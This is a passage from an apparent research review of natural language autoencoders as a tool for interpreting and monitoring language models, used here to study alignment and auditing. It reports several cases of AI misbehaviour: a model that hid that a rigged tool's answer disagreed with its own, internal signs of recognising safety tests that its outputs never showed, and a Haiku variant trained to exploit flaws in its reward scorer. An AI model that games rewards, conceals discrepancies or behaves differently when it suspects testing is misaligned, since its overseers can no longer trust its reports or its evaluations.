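FVE is a poor substitute, for the reasons that apply to any reconstruction, and NLAs raise a more specific concern. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that about 95% of the improvement in reconstruction during training lay outside the J-space. If the J-space matters as much in Qwen as it did for two-step questions in Claude, most of the improvement in FVE came from the less influential part of the activations. This comparison is tentative because it combines results from different models and relies on a single training run.

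A proper test would have to replace the activations at every token position, which would take a lot of computation. At about 500 tokens per description, the verbalizer would have to write about half a million tokens for a 1,000-token text. Another obstacle is that the reconstructor is a large decoder, so it could itself supply information missing from the description.

### Descriptions as a source of hypotheses

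Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and using other methods to confirm what they suggest. They don't present reconstruction as proof of an explanation. The strongest case for NLAs is that they can suggest an idea nobody had thought to test. With a probe or an activation oracle, the researcher has to choose a question first, and the question may prompt the oracle to guess.

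For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and they confirmed this independently of the NLA by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return a wrong answer, 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

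#### Awareness of being tested

A hypothesis is harder to confirm independently when it concerns a belief that doesn't appear in the model's output. Anthropic uses NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. The model's output never expressed suspicion in the test runs.

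Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by comparing tests with real use, steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing, and rewriting test prompts to be more realistic. The measure moved in the expected direction each time, although some changes from rewriting were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use. They object that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format could respond in the same way, so the checks don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

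#### Finding a hidden objective

In an auditing exercise, AI agents had to work out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. The model's developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, and agents without one in less than 3%.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights held the same knowledge. It may have detected a behaviour in the activation and added the reason from its own weights, just as verbalizers trained on invented biographies added facts that the target model lacked. The stated reason is still a useful lead for an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the target model was representing that reason at that token.

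### Reasoning within a single forward pass

Descriptions would be especially useful for monitoring if they could reveal calculation steps that a model does not write out. A later test checked whether they do, using about 900 competition math problems and released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer immediately, without written working, and the verbalizer described the activation from just before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded the descriptions.

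The table covers the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of them.

| Content of the description | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, anywhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that leads to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| A mostly coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

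When Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description contained the right formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Such impressive descriptions were rare, and almost no description identified a mistake that explained a wrong answer. This may partly reflect the models rather than the NLAs, because a model that guesses has no reasoning to describe, and it may not have settled on its answer by the layer that the NLA reads.

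The pattern could also arise if the verbalizer recovers the problem and the likely answer from the activation, then makes up suitable steps, which is easier when the answer is correct. To see whether reconstruction scores could rule this out, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problem statement alone. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the verbalizer's description, but the best of ten did about as well.

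Reconstruction was also too coarse to capture the details of a calculation. The researchers varied the price of a can of soup in one problem, which changed how many cans a dollar would buy. For all three NLAs, each reconstruction was further from the original activation than the average activation across these variants was, so FVE measured on the variants alone was below zero. Gemma's descriptions still carried some information about the price, while Qwen's showed no sign of it.

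Bazzani and Mossing found a related problem with Qwen3-8B. They scored descriptions on whether they mentioned a plausible method for solving a math problem. The score rose early in reinforcement learning, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that space in the descriptions is limited, and that details of the method may help reconstruction less than other content that could use the same space.

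Steering on the invisible reasoning looked more promising at first, but edits taken from other problems turned out to work almost as well. One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma wrongly answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and steered with the difference, Gemma gave the correct answer, 6. But across 65 problems that looked suitable, a problem's own edit corrected the answer in 11 cases, and an edit from a randomly chosen other problem did so in 10.
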